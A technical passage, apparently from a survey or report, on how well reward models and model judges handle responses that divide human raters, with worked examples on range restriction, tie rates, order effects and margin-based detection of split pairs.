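Jiang and colleagues tested a related prediction, that automatic scorers agree less well with people on responses that divide them. Besides its 500 pairs, Infinity-Chat contains 750 single responses, 15 for each of 50 prompts, and 25 people rated each response from 1 to 5. The team compared these human ratings with three kinds of automatic score:

- the rewards from six reward models that ranked near the top of the RewardBench benchmark;
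- the ratings from four model judges, including GPT-4o and versions of Prometheus, an open judge model;
- the perplexity of each response under 56 language models, a number that is high when a model assigns the text a low probability.

The team correlated each scorer's output with the mean human rating. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. For pairs, the team correlated the difference between the two automatic scores with the difference in human preference. It then repeated the calculation on the most contested items. These were the 60% to 95% of pairs with the most disagreement and the 2% to 16% of single responses with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the 25 ratings spread over the five scores.

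Jiang and colleagues report that correlations fell substantially on the contested items, for both single responses and pairs. They also fell on responses of similar human-rated quality. The paper's text refers to Pearson correlations, which use the values themselves, but its chart captions refer to Spearman correlations, which use only the ranks.

### Why a good scorer can show the same drop

A correlation depends on how much the human means differ as well as on how accurate the scorer is. In the next table, one scorer rates eight invented responses in two groups. In both groups, its scores alternate between 0.2 too high and 0.2 too low.

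| Group | Mean human ratings | Scorer's ratings | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means far apart | 2.0, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0 | 2.2, 2.8, 4.2, 4.8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Means close together | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.1, 2.8, 3.3, 3.0 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The scorer is equally accurate in both groups, but the correlation is close to zero in the second group because errors of 0.2 are larger than the differences between the human means. Statisticians call this range restriction.

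Choosing responses with high entropy almost always causes range restriction. The entropy of 25 ratings on a five-point scale is highest when each score is given five times, which makes the mean exactly 3. A response with a mean near 5 cannot have high entropy, because nearly everyone must have rated it 4 or 5. The most contested responses therefore have means close to the middle of the scale. Similarly, a pair that splits votes almost evenly usually has a small difference in human preference.

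Disagreement also makes the human means less precise. Suppose the true means have a standard deviation of 0.6 in the full set and 0.2 among contested responses, and ratings of the same response have standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 respectively. With 25 raters per response, even a scorer that knew every true mean would correlate with the measured means at only 0.55 on the contested responses, compared with 0.95 in the full set.

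The contested subsets of single responses are also small. The top 2% of 750 responses is 15 responses, and in a sample that small, a true correlation of 0 could easily appear as anything between −0.5 and 0.5. The top 16% is 120 responses, for which the range is about −0.18 to 0.18. The pair subsets are larger, from 300 to 475 pairs, but they overlap heavily with the full set. Testing 66 scorers does not remove the problem, because every scorer is compared with the same human means.

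Jiang and colleagues compared scorers with mean ratings because raters may prefer different responses even when the responses' average ratings are similar, which suggests that the responses are equally good. They wanted to know whether scorers reflect that. They also report that other ways of selecting the subsets gave consistent results. Neither point addresses range restriction, since any method that selects contested or similar responses tends to narrow the range of means.

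*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) re-examines three of the paper's claims about language models giving homogeneous answers to open-ended prompts: that metaphors about time form two clusters, that responses are unusually similar, and that only changes to training can fix the homogeneity. It does not re-examine the rating experiment.

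Schaeffer and colleagues' main objection is that a similarity figure needs a suitable baseline. The original paper treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but they found that 20% to 32% of response pairs expressing different ideas already exceed that threshold. The objection still applies to a drop in correlation, which also needs a baseline.

The 25 ratings per response make such a baseline possible. A tester can divide the raters at random into two halves, calculate each half's mean rating for every response, and correlate the two sets of means in the full set and in the contested subset. With the standard deviations assumed above, this correlation would fall from about 0.82 in the full set to 0.18 in the contested subset. If the scorers' correlations fall no faster than the raters' own, the drop gives no information about the scorers. As a second control, a tester can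 compare contested responses with responses that have the same range of mean ratings but on which raters agreed.

Even with these controls, correlation would not show how strongly a reward model favours one response, because multiplying every reward by ten makes every margin ten times larger but leaves the correlation unchanged. Measuring excessive margins between equally good responses requires testing the margins directly.

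### Different scores for equally good responses

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, propose such a test. They call a reward model oversensitive if it gives different scores to equally good responses, and they replace accuracy with two measures. Both use a tolerance ε, the largest margin that still counts as a tie:

- Discriminative ability is the chance that a better response outscores a worse one by more than ε.
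- Specificity is the chance that the rewards of two equally good responses differ by no more than ε.

Most benchmarks contain only pairs with a better and a worse response, so they measure whether a model prefers the better response but not how strongly it favours one when neither is better. The top models reach 94% on the original RewardBench and 84% on RewardBench 2. The "Ties" prompts in RewardBench 2 are relevant to oversensitivity, but Viswanathan and colleagues note that they contribute only a sixteenth of the average score.

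Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", with six correct answers and two wrong ones. A Skywork reward model from 2024 gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a reward of −1.3. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, got −19.3, lower than the −18.8 for Jack Sock, who won nothing that year. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the margin of 18 between the two correct answers would mean about one rater in 66 million prefers "Robert Farah".

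With ε set at 3, this model had a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of 25%. That tolerance is generous, because a margin of 3 corresponds to a 95/5 division of raters. ArmoRM, another 2024 reward model with a much narrower scale, scored 58.3% and 18.7% on the same measures at a tolerance of 0.008. Eight answers to one prompt are too few to show how common the problem is, but they show that a model can separate most right answers from wrong ones and still strongly prefer some right answers to others.

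Viswanathan and colleagues also show mathematically that a perfect ranking does not prevent oversensitivity. In their simplest model, responses belong to quality levels a distance s apart in reward, and each reward includes an error spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. The errors are too small to put a worse response above a better one, so discriminative ability at ε = 0 is 100%. Two equally good responses almost never get exactly the same reward, so specificity is 0%. With ε measured in units of s, and for responses one quality level apart,

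discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

| Tolerance ε | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 94% | 56% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

The average peaks at five sixths, so under these assumptions no single tolerance lets the raw rewards do well on both tasks. Rounding the rewards into groups can do better. If responses are either good or bad, a cut-off halfway between the two average rewards gives 100% on both measures.

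In practice nobody knows where the quality levels lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a reward model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. They use the variation between runs to decide which rewards are close enough to share a group. On the "Ties" prompts, this consistently reduced oversensitivity in a set of popular reward models, but it also modestly reduced their ability to tell better responses from worse ones. The variation between runs reflects the model's own instability, though, and a model can score a response very consistently even when raters disagree about it.

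The method also rests on a contestable definition of "equally good". Viswanathan and colleagues treat unequal preferences between equally useful responses as an artefact of personal context, interpretation or bias. By that standard, a reward model should score two responses equally even if raters lean 70/30 for reasons of taste. If the margin should instead reflect the share of raters who prefer each response, it should be 0.85. Their test suits correct answers to a factual question better than pairs on which raters hold opposing views.

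A tester who has rater votes can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a tolerance that corresponds to a predicted split among raters. For a Bradley–Terry model, a tolerance of 0.41 treats a pair as tied if the predicted split is 60/40 or closer. Specificity is then the share of near-even pairs whose margin is within 0.41, and the tester can report it separately for pairs that raters called ties and pairs on which they took opposite sides.

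The Skywork model, ArmoRM and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested all date from 2024, so their figures may not hold for a reward model released in 2026. Checking a newer model takes little work, because scoring all 500 Infinity-Chat pairs requires 1,000 reward calculations and the 25 votes on each pair are already available. The votes are a fair test only if the model's developer did not train on them.

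## Measuring how model judges decide split pairs

A model judge's verdict doesn't include a margin between the two responses, so testers measure how often the judge names a winner in each group of pairs. If a judge that can call ties detected disagreement among raters, it would name a winner less often on split pairs than on pairs where raters agreed on the better response. Zhang and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that the judge named a winner about as often on both.

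### Run each pair in both orders

The judge's prompt has to offer a tie explicitly. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o often took a side on questions without an agreed answer when the prompt offered no neutral option. The judge also has to see each pair twice, once in each order, because reversing the order often changes the verdict.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judge models 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Each judge saw every pair of responses in both orders. If it picked the same response both times, that response won. Any other combination counted as a tie.

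This rule combines cases where the judge calls the responses equal both times with cases where its verdict depends on their order. Subtracting the published rates from each other separates the two.

| Judge | Same winner in both orders | Tie in both orders | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.7% | 0.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.1% | 0.7% | 14.2% |
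| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.5% | 0.5% | 17.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.9% | 0.6% | 21.5% |

All five judges could answer "tie", but they gave that answer in both orders on 1% of the pairs or fewer. Almost every tie in the results came from a verdict that changed when the order was reversed. Such a change can mean that the responses are close or that the judge favours whichever response comes first, so a tester should record the three outcomes separately. Repeating the runs is also worthwhile. When each judge assessed a subset of about 500 comparisons three times, GPT-6 Luna reached the same result every time on only 81% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so on all of them.

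These figures can't show how the judges treat split pairs because each comparison has only one user's vote. Han and Kim also left out the comparisons that users called ties, which probably raised the share with a winner.

### How often the judge named a winner

Zhang and colleagues used the judge prompt from Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, on the strata described earlier. They do not say which language model they used as the judge, so readers cannot tell which generation of judges the result describes. The table gives the share of pairs on which the judge named a winner.

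| Stratum | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Split, all | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Split, substantial | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often on split pairs as on agreed preferences, and 31 percentage points less often on agreed ties. A gap that size would be hard to explain by chance even if the test contained only 20 agreed ties. The judge therefore used the tie option mostly when the raters also saw little difference. One explanation is that the verdict depends on how different the responses look. A long answer and a short one differ visibly, which gives the judge a basis for picking a winner and also divides the raters.

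The HelpSteer2 result is less clear. The rates for all split pairs together lie between those for agreed ties and agreed preferences, as expected if the judge partly recognised disagreement. But if the judge saw the same 500 held-out pairs as the reward models, only about 120 were split, so the 57.3% has a margin of error of about 9 points. That range includes the rates for both agreed ties and agreed preferences. Agreed ties also mean something different in HelpSteer2, because its raters scored each response separately. Two responses with equal scores can still differ enough for a judge to choose between them when it sees them together.

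This judge declared a tie on only about a quarter of the split pairs in MultiPref, so it failed on the rest if the goal is to declare a tie on every split pair. The published rates can't be used to measure how well it predicts the majority's choice, because they combine 3–1 and 2–2 votes and don't show which side the judge picked. A new test should report the two kinds of vote separately and record the judge's choice.

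### What the judge favours when raters are split

Zhang and colleagues found that, on split pairs, a judge favours some types of response more often than others. If it favoured each type equally often, its errors would largely cancel across a benchmark. To study refusals, they took split MultiPref pairs whose prompts came from Anthropic's collection of harmful requests, and used a language model to label what each refusal contained. They then counted how often the judge preferred a refusal with a given feature to one without it.

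| Feature of the refusal | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Suggests a solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Criticises the user's request or values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| States plainly that the model cannot comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

The judge called a tie on at most 12% of these pairs, compared with 26% of all split MultiPref pairs, so it was more decisive than usual about refusals. When one response complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

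A bare refusal is usually short, so this preference may partly reflect a preference for longer text, which earlier researchers had found in model judges. The raters may also lean the same way. If three of every four raters preferred refusals that suggest a solution, a judge that chose them 74% of the time would match the raters overall. Zhang and colleagues do not report the raters' votes by feature, but a tester who has the individual votes can calculate the share of raters who preferred these refusals and compare it with the judge's rate.

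For vague prompts, the researchers used CocoNot, a set of requests that a model should not simply carry out as written. They compared answers that covered several readings of the prompt with answers that asked the user to clarify. The judge scored each response separately, and the answers covering several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, against 6.94 for the requests for clarification. The responses had passed CocoNot's own evaluation, but nobody collected votes on which kind people preferred. The result was similar in a small sample from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. On six vague prompts where one model asked for clarification, that model's response lost five times.

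The format of the test may explain part of the gap. A clarifying question is useful when the user's reply leads to a better answer, but a judge given only one turn cannot score that improvement. Developers would need to test whole conversations to measure the benefit.

Other judges may have different leanings. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 judge models to compare the responses in 50,013 pairs, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. On 23% of the pairs, at least a third of the judges that named a winner chose the less popular response. Yet when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons (excluding two judges with severe position bias). In one example, 19 judges split 8–11 over two home-workout plans. All 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on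 insightfulness found the other more insightful.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the judges mostly identified the same differences between responses but weighted them differently. The judges agreed less on the attributes that matter most for factual questions. When they chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. In a small study, seven human raters showed a similar pattern on 21 selected cases, with 57.6% agreement overall and 92.8% on attributes. The winner of a split pair therefore depends heavily on which judge a developer uses.

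### Pairwise prompts and separate scores

When a judge scores each response separately, equal scores count as a tie. The same model can call far more ties this way than with a pairwise prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of responses to Chatbot Arena prompts. With separate scores from 0 to 100, 59.8% of pairs tied. With a pairwise prompt that offered A, B or a tie, GPT-5 called a tie on 3.9%.

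The reference was a quality score that the dataset provides for each response. These scores do not record how many raters preferred each side, so the test cannot identify split pairs, but it can show whether the extra verdicts agreed with the reference. On 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference favoured one response. The pairwise prompt picked a winner on 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the reference scores were close to 94.1% where they were far apart. Many of the ties in the separate scores therefore hid a real difference that the judge could detect.

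With the pairwise prompt, the judge also picked winners where the reference had none. The published totals imply that about 520 pairs tied on both the separate scores and the reference. These pairs are the closest equivalent in this data to an agreed tie. Even if every pairwise tie not already accounted for fell in this group, the judge still picked a winner in more than 60% of them.

Scoring each response separately produces more ties, but that alone doesn't make it better at detecting disagreement. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on the 100-point scale, so many responses of different quality got the same score. The pattern reverses on finer scales. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, reports that judge scores were rarely identical, although people expressed no clear preference in 30% of 4,270 annotations.

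A pairwise prompt does not always produce a winner either. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models choose the more relevant of two search passages, with relevance grades as the reference. The models called ties on about 24% to 45% of pairs, and did so more often when the grades were closer. Since the reference graded one passage higher, these ties were missed differences, not signs of balanced opinion.

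Radharapu and colleagues compared the two methods on questions chosen because people disagree about them. Their benchmark has ten datasets, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste. For most datasets that record human answers, they kept questions on which at most 70% of people gave the same answer. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, answered the questions directly and then judged short essays arguing for each side.

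The models were far less neutral as judges than when they answered directly. On controversial questions, GPT-4o's rate of neutral answers fell by 79 percentage points with a pairwise prompt and by 61 points with separate scores. On ambiguous inferences about short stories, its rate was 24 points lower than in direct answers with a pairwise prompt, but 16 points higher with separate scores. Across the models, pairwise judging generally reduced neutrality the most.

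This result partly reflects the task, because the judges used the MT-Bench prompts, which ask about general quality. One essay could win because it was better written, whatever the judge's view of the question. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges' explanations emphasised reasoning and presentation. GPT-4o gave bare one-word answers very low scores and treated them as nearly equal. Essay quality less easily explains why, on the categories with recorded human answers, the judges that took sides most consistently were also further from the human distribution.

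Prompt wording can change the tie rate as much as the scoring method does. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash with five versions of a pairwise prompt, each telling the judge more firmly to ignore citations and source labels. One test used 100 pairs in which both responses reached the right answer but the one with citations skipped a reasoning step. Both human annotators preferred the complete response in 91 of these pairs. The firmer prompts stopped the judges from rewarding citations, but also led them to call ties on some pairs where both annotators had preferred the complete response. Accuracy on plainly wrong answers stayed at 93% or higher.

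A developer could therefore make a judge appear to respect disagreement by telling it to call more ties. Comparing results on split pairs and agreed preferences guards against this. If a new prompt lowers the win rate by 30 points on both, the judge has become more reluctant to choose but no better at recognising disagreement. A useful change lowers the win rate much more on split pairs than on agreed preferences. Testing whether a judge's stated confidence could also identify disagreement belongs with the tests of small margins.

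### Judge accuracy falls as raters disagree

The studies so far mostly count winners and ties. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) measures judges' accuracy at different levels of human agreement. Its dataset, UPHELD, contains conversations by professional writers. Five people compared each model-written turn with the writer's original and rated its content, style and reasonableness. The raters' most common label serves as the reference answer. These labels are ratings of single turns, not preferences between two responses.

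| Agreement among the five raters | Human raters | Judge, five-point score | Judge, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gave the same label | 47% | 34% | 75.5% |
| Three or four gave the same label | 69% | 38% | 80% |
| All five gave the same label | 100% | 63% | 93% |

Judges matched the most common label much more often when all five raters agreed than when the raters split. Asking judges to explain their answers did not remove this difference. Subasic and colleagues read these results as evidence that human disagreement measures how difficult an item is.

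Accuracy drops on split pairs partly because the reference label comes from a small sample of raters. Suppose 60% of all possible raters prefer A and a judge always picks A. A panel of five raters will favor A only 68% of the time, so the judge scores 68% even though it always picks the side that most people prefer. On a 90/10 pair, the same judge would score 99%. A judge's accuracy on split pairs should therefore be compared with the score it would get by always picking the side that most people prefer.

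Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, found a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models and three law-trained annotators classified the legal philosophy behind 220 US Supreme Court opinions on 14 scales, with "hard to say" as an option. The study measured each model's agreement with each annotator's own labels, then averaged over the three annotators. The models agreed most with the annotators on the same five scales where the annotators agreed most with each other.

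A judge's verdict on a divided pair can still be useful despite its lower accuracy. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a judge chose the more persuasive of two arguments. The judge matched the human majority on 72% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. Matching a majority is easier than matching one person, so this comparison favors the judge. A fairer check set one person aside and measured how well that person and the judge each matched everyone else. The judge did at least as well as the person in 84.1% of these comparisons. A judge can therefore predict which way a divided group leans about as well as a typical member of it.

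Agreement among model judges is a poor substitute for agreement among people. Han and Kim describe an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve judges assessed 1,460 comparisons. When all twelve chose the same response, the user who had voted agreed only 60.6% of the time. Each comparison relies on one user's vote, so some of those mismatches may come from unusual voters and others from a bias that the judges share, and the data cannot separate the two.

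### When a benchmark needs a winner

A benchmark can rank systems without a winner on every pair, although a judge that often calls ties can make ranking harder. Han and Kim count a tie as half a win for each system and still obtain a ranking. Ties in human judgments are also informative. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models, and 21.1% where the two models were nearly equal. Discarding the ties made some differences between models look larger than they were.

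Wrong verdicts on split pairs average out over many prompts only if the errors fall evenly on the systems, which is unlikely because the judge prefers some response types to others. Suppose raters have no overall preference between systems X and Y. On the 10% of prompts that are vague, X asks for clarification and Y covers several interpretations. If the judge picks Y on 80% of the vague prompts and splits evenly on the rest, Y wins 53% of all comparisons. With 1,000 prompts, that lead is just within the range of chance. With 10,000, it is statistically clear, so adding prompts makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

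Han and Kim found that averaging works for some judges and fails for others. They ranked nine systems by each judge's verdicts and by the users' votes, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The median was 0.67, below the 0.8 they had set in advance as the threshold for a stable ranking.

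Haiku and Flash-Lite each reproduced the users' preference on 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a sizeable gap in the users' votes, using only 25 verdicts per pair. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus 5.5 failed to reproduce that preference reliably on eight pairs and GPT-6 Luna on 16. These results measure agreement with Arena users, not correctness, so Haiku's lead over the larger Opus does not show that it judges quality better.

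Making a judge pick a winner is reasonable on questions of fact. It is also reasonable when the aim is to predict what most users will choose, provided the designer has checked the judge against human votes on split pairs. A third case is when the developer wants the model to follow a particular standard. For example, Radharapu and colleagues note that countries have different laws on alcohol, and that a developer may want its model to take the local position. The designer should then write the standard down instead of relying on how the judge weighs attributes by default. Cao and colleagues applied a chosen standard by keeping each judge's attribute comparisons and learning new weights from a target set of labels, which raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%.

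Where none of these reasons applies, Zhang and colleagues recommend scoring general ability only on pairs with high agreement. To find divisive prompts to remove, they use a reward model that predicts disagreement. A designer with several votes per pair can first rank the systems with and without the split pairs. If the order changes, the designer should publish both rankings, because the difference comes from pairs on which people disagreed.

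## Testing whether a small margin identifies a split pair

Developers who want to remove split pairs from a benchmark, or treat them differently in training, must first find them. Collecting 25 votes on every pair is expensive, whereas computing a reward model's margin takes little compute. If margins were smallest on the pairs that divide raters, developers could use them to find split pairs without collecting the votes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on reward models from 2024 and found that a small margin identified split pairs no better than guessing.

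### The test on six pairs

The tester calculates the size of the margin, |r(A) − r(B)|, for every pair, ranks the pairs from smallest margin to largest, and treats those with the smallest margins as the most likely to split raters. For a Bradley–Terry model, ranking by the distance between the predicted share and 50% gives the same order. The six invented pairs below are in that order.

| Pair | Votes | Size of margin | Group |
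|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three ties, one for A | 0.3 | Agreed tie |
| 2 | Two for A, two for B | 0.5 | Split |
| 3 | Four for A | 0.9 | Agreed preference |
| 4 | Three for A, one for B | 1.1 | Split |
| 5 | Two for A, two for B | 1.4 | Split |
| 6 | Four for A | 2.0 | Agreed preference |

The AUROC is the fraction of comparisons between a split pair and a non-split pair in which the split pair has the smaller margin, with ties counted as half. Pair 2 has a smaller margin than two of the three non-split pairs, 3 and 6. Pairs 4 and 5 each have a smaller margin than only pair 6. The split pair therefore has the smaller margin in four of the nine comparisons, which gives an AUROC of 0.44.

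Using a cut-off fails in the same way. Flagging every margin below 1.0 picks out pairs 1, 2 and 3, but only pair 2 is a split. AUROC summarises the results across all cut-offs, so the tester does not have to choose one.

The result also depends on which pairs count as "not split". Leaving out pair 1, which raters agreed was a tie, raises the AUROC to 0.67, because the split pair then has the smaller margin in four of six comparisons.

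### What the 2024 reward models scored

The table gives the AUROC that Zhang and colleagues report for each reward model with a single score per response.

| Reward model | Training labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | Majority label | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | Every rater's label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Regression, 8B | Aggregated ratings | – | 0.488 |
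| Regression, 8B | Every rater's rating | – | 0.481 |
| Skywork, 27B | As released | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron, 70B | As released | 0.400 | – |

Every AUROC is below 0.5, the value expected from guessing, but most are too close to 0.5 to show that split pairs tend to have larger margins. For an AUROC near 0.5, the 95% margin of error is about 0.08 on MultiPref, which has about 55 substantial splits among 500 pairs, and about 0.07 on HelpSteer2, which has about 75 substantial splits. Only Nemotron's 0.400 is clearly below 0.5. Its margins tended to be larger on split pairs, so using large margins to identify them would have given 0.600.

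Noise in the votes cannot explain these results, because in the earlier example a detector that used the true division of raters still reached 0.78 despite many wrong labels. The reward models were also not generally poor at predicting raters' choices, since the four trained on HelpSteer2 gave the higher reward to the raters' preferred response 67% to 68% of the time.

### Whether agreed ties were in the test

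One possible explanation is that raters find the two responses in a small-margin pair equally good. This could lower the AUROC only if the pairs that the detector should leave unflagged included pairs that raters agreed were tied.

The paper does not make clear whether agreed ties counted as negatives. It defines the task as finding pairs with "significantly diverging preferences" while wrongly flagging few "high-agreement preferences". Elsewhere, it uses the second phrase for pairs on which raters agreed about a winner and has a separate name for agreed ties, so the definition, read literally, leaves agreed ties out. But it does not report removing them from the 500 test pairs, and a plain two-way test would count every pair that is not a split as a negative. It is also unclear whether the positives included all splits or only the substantial ones.

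The average margins allow a rough estimate of the AUROC. The regression model trained on aggregated ratings averaged 1.57 points on agreed preferences, 1.34 on substantial splits and 0.86 on agreed ties. If margins within each group follow an exponential distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, a substantial split would have a smaller margin than an agreed preference 54% of the time and a smaller margin than an agreed tie 39% of the time. If a third of the negatives were agreed ties, the AUROC would be 0.49, close to the reported 0.488. This suggests that the test included ties, but with a margin of error of 0.07, a test without ties, which would have an expected AUROC of 0.54, could also have produced 0.488 by chance.

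If ties were included, even a perfect Bradley–Terry model would have scored badly. It would give every pair that raters agreed was a tie a margin near 0 and a pair they split 3–1 a margin of about 1.10, so the ties would look more divided. With ties as a third of the negatives and no split exactly even, its AUROC could not exceed 0.67.

### Why split pairs can have large margins

Agreed ties cannot fully explain the AUROC of 0.400. Nemotron gave agreed preferences about twice the margin of agreed ties. If its margins on split pairs had been well below those on agreed preferences, an AUROC that low would have required many ties. A more likely reason, though still an inference, is that divisive pairs often differ in ways that affect a reward model's scores. Verbosity and format were among the most common causes of the splits that Zhang and colleagues examined, and a reward model that favours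 long or heavily formatted answers will give such pairs a large margin.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea in *Beyond the Binary*, using 150 pairs and a small reward model that was popular at the time. Three annotators estimated how ten people would divide over each pair, and the team averaged their estimates. The reward model's predicted share was off by an average of 16 percentage points on prompts with a single correct answer and 26 points on prompts with several acceptable answers. The average error was 18 points on the 26 pairs whose responses merely paraphrased each other and 24 points on the rest.

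The model therefore did worst on questions of taste and somewhat better where the responses were nearly identical. The paper illustrates how this would look in margins with the question of which season is best, where the model gives "Fall" an 85% chance against "Summer" but only 68% against "Autumn". These are probabilities from one example, and the average errors do not show whether the model was too decisive or favoured the wrong response. The shares are also guesses about what other people prefer, not votes.

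Cao and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. They checked how often two model judges both gave a stable answer about which response had more of some attribute, such as clarity. Both did so on 18.7% of attribute comparisons for the pairs that most divided the judges and 26.1% for the remaining pairs, so the divisive pairs had fewer clear differences. This may not hold for pairs that divide people rather than models.

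A tester who has the votes can distinguish the explanations by calculating two AUROCs, one for splits against agreed preferences and one for splits against agreed ties. If small margins only mark indifference, the first AUROC should be well above 0.5 and the second well below it. If visible differences inflate the margins on splits, the first should also stay near 0.5. Any improvement when the calculation is repeated on pairs of similar length and format would show how much of the failure comes from style.

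### A margin can predict accuracy without detecting splits

Developers often treat a small margin as a sign that a scorer is unsure, which can be reasonable. In *ReFigBench*, a judge separately scored the two reconstructed scientific figures in each pair, and the margin was the gap between the scores. When annotators clearly preferred one figure, the judge scored it higher 72.4% of the time, and this rate rose as the margin grew.

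A low match rate on small-margin pairs can have two causes. Suppose the judge matches people's choices on 55% of these pairs. People may divide 55/45 on each pair, in which case a small margin does identify a split. Or people may all agree on every pair, and the judge may pick the wrong response on 45% of them. Telling these cases apart requires more than one vote per pair. *ReFigBench* has more than one annotator on only 154 pairs, where independent annotators agreed 59.1% of the time, and it does not report whether that rate changes with the judge's margin.

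### Why rescaling cannot help

A natural repair for overconfident margins is temperature scaling, which divides each of them by a constant T, the temperature, before converting it into a share:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / T)

As the discussion of calibration explained, this leaves the order of the margins unchanged, and so also the AUROC.

In the six-pair example, the predicted shares for the favoured response are 57%, 62%, 71%, 75%, 80% and 88%. With T = 2 they become 54%, 56%, 61%, 63%, 67% and 73%. A rule that flags predictions of 60/40 or closer then catches two pairs instead of one, but it still flags the agreed tie before any of the splits, and the AUROC is still 0.44.

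The 2024 reward models show nearly the same result. Training on every rater's label mostly rescaled their margins, and no AUROC changed by more than 0.02.

A correction can change the ranking only if it treats pairs differently. For example, a developer could fit one temperature for requests that may call for a refusal and another for factual questions. If refusals divide raters more often, a higher temperature for them would move those pairs up the list of likely splits. The improvement would come from knowing the type of prompt, so the developer still could not tell a split refusal pair from one that raters agreed on.

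Rescaled scores can therefore mislead anyone who uses them pair by pair. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how many of an annotator's labels an expert must inspect to distinguish careful work from guessing. This is harder when most pairs are close calls, so they needed the true share of people who prefer each response. Where a dataset lacked preference probabilities, they calibrated an open preference model and used its predictions. For three of their four datasets, they estimated that the expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels.

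Such an estimate can be wrong even when the model is calibrated. In the earlier test set, raters divide 90/10 on half the pairs and 50/50 on the other half. Suppose the expert wants to tell a fully attentive annotator from one who guesses on 20% of pairs. With the true shares, the formula that Liu and colleagues use requires at least about 110 labels before the two error rates can add up to as little as 10%. With a calibrated model that predicts 70% for every pair, the minimum rises to about 430. The model's average is right, but its predictions don't distinguish the 90/10 pairs, which make careless work easy to spot, from the 50/50 pairs.

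### A judge's own confidence

Model judges offer other signals, such as token-level confidence, the probability that the judge assigns to the word or letter of its verdict. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* measured it in four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, that chose the more relevant of two search passages. The prompt forced a choice, so the study counted a "tie" when a judge picked different passages after their order changed.

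On about 75% of these contradictory pairs, the judge's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders. Confidence also barely differed between right and wrong answers. On one of the two test sets, Gemma's average confidence was 0.979 when it picked the more relevant passage and 0.963 when it picked the other. For Llama, the figures were 0.981 and 0.978.

A tester can partly fix this by converting both verdicts into probabilities for the same passage and averaging them. A judge that is 97% confident in whichever passage comes first gives A probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, which average 0.5. The average exposes the contradiction but doesn't show whether people disagree, because a judge that always prefers the first passage produces the same 0.5 even when people agree. *BayesJudge* (2026) tries to separate these causes by using human and model verdicts on the same comparisons to jointly estimate each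 item's ambiguity, each rater's tendency to err, and the effect of presentation order. Its ambiguity estimates would need checking against pairs with many human votes.

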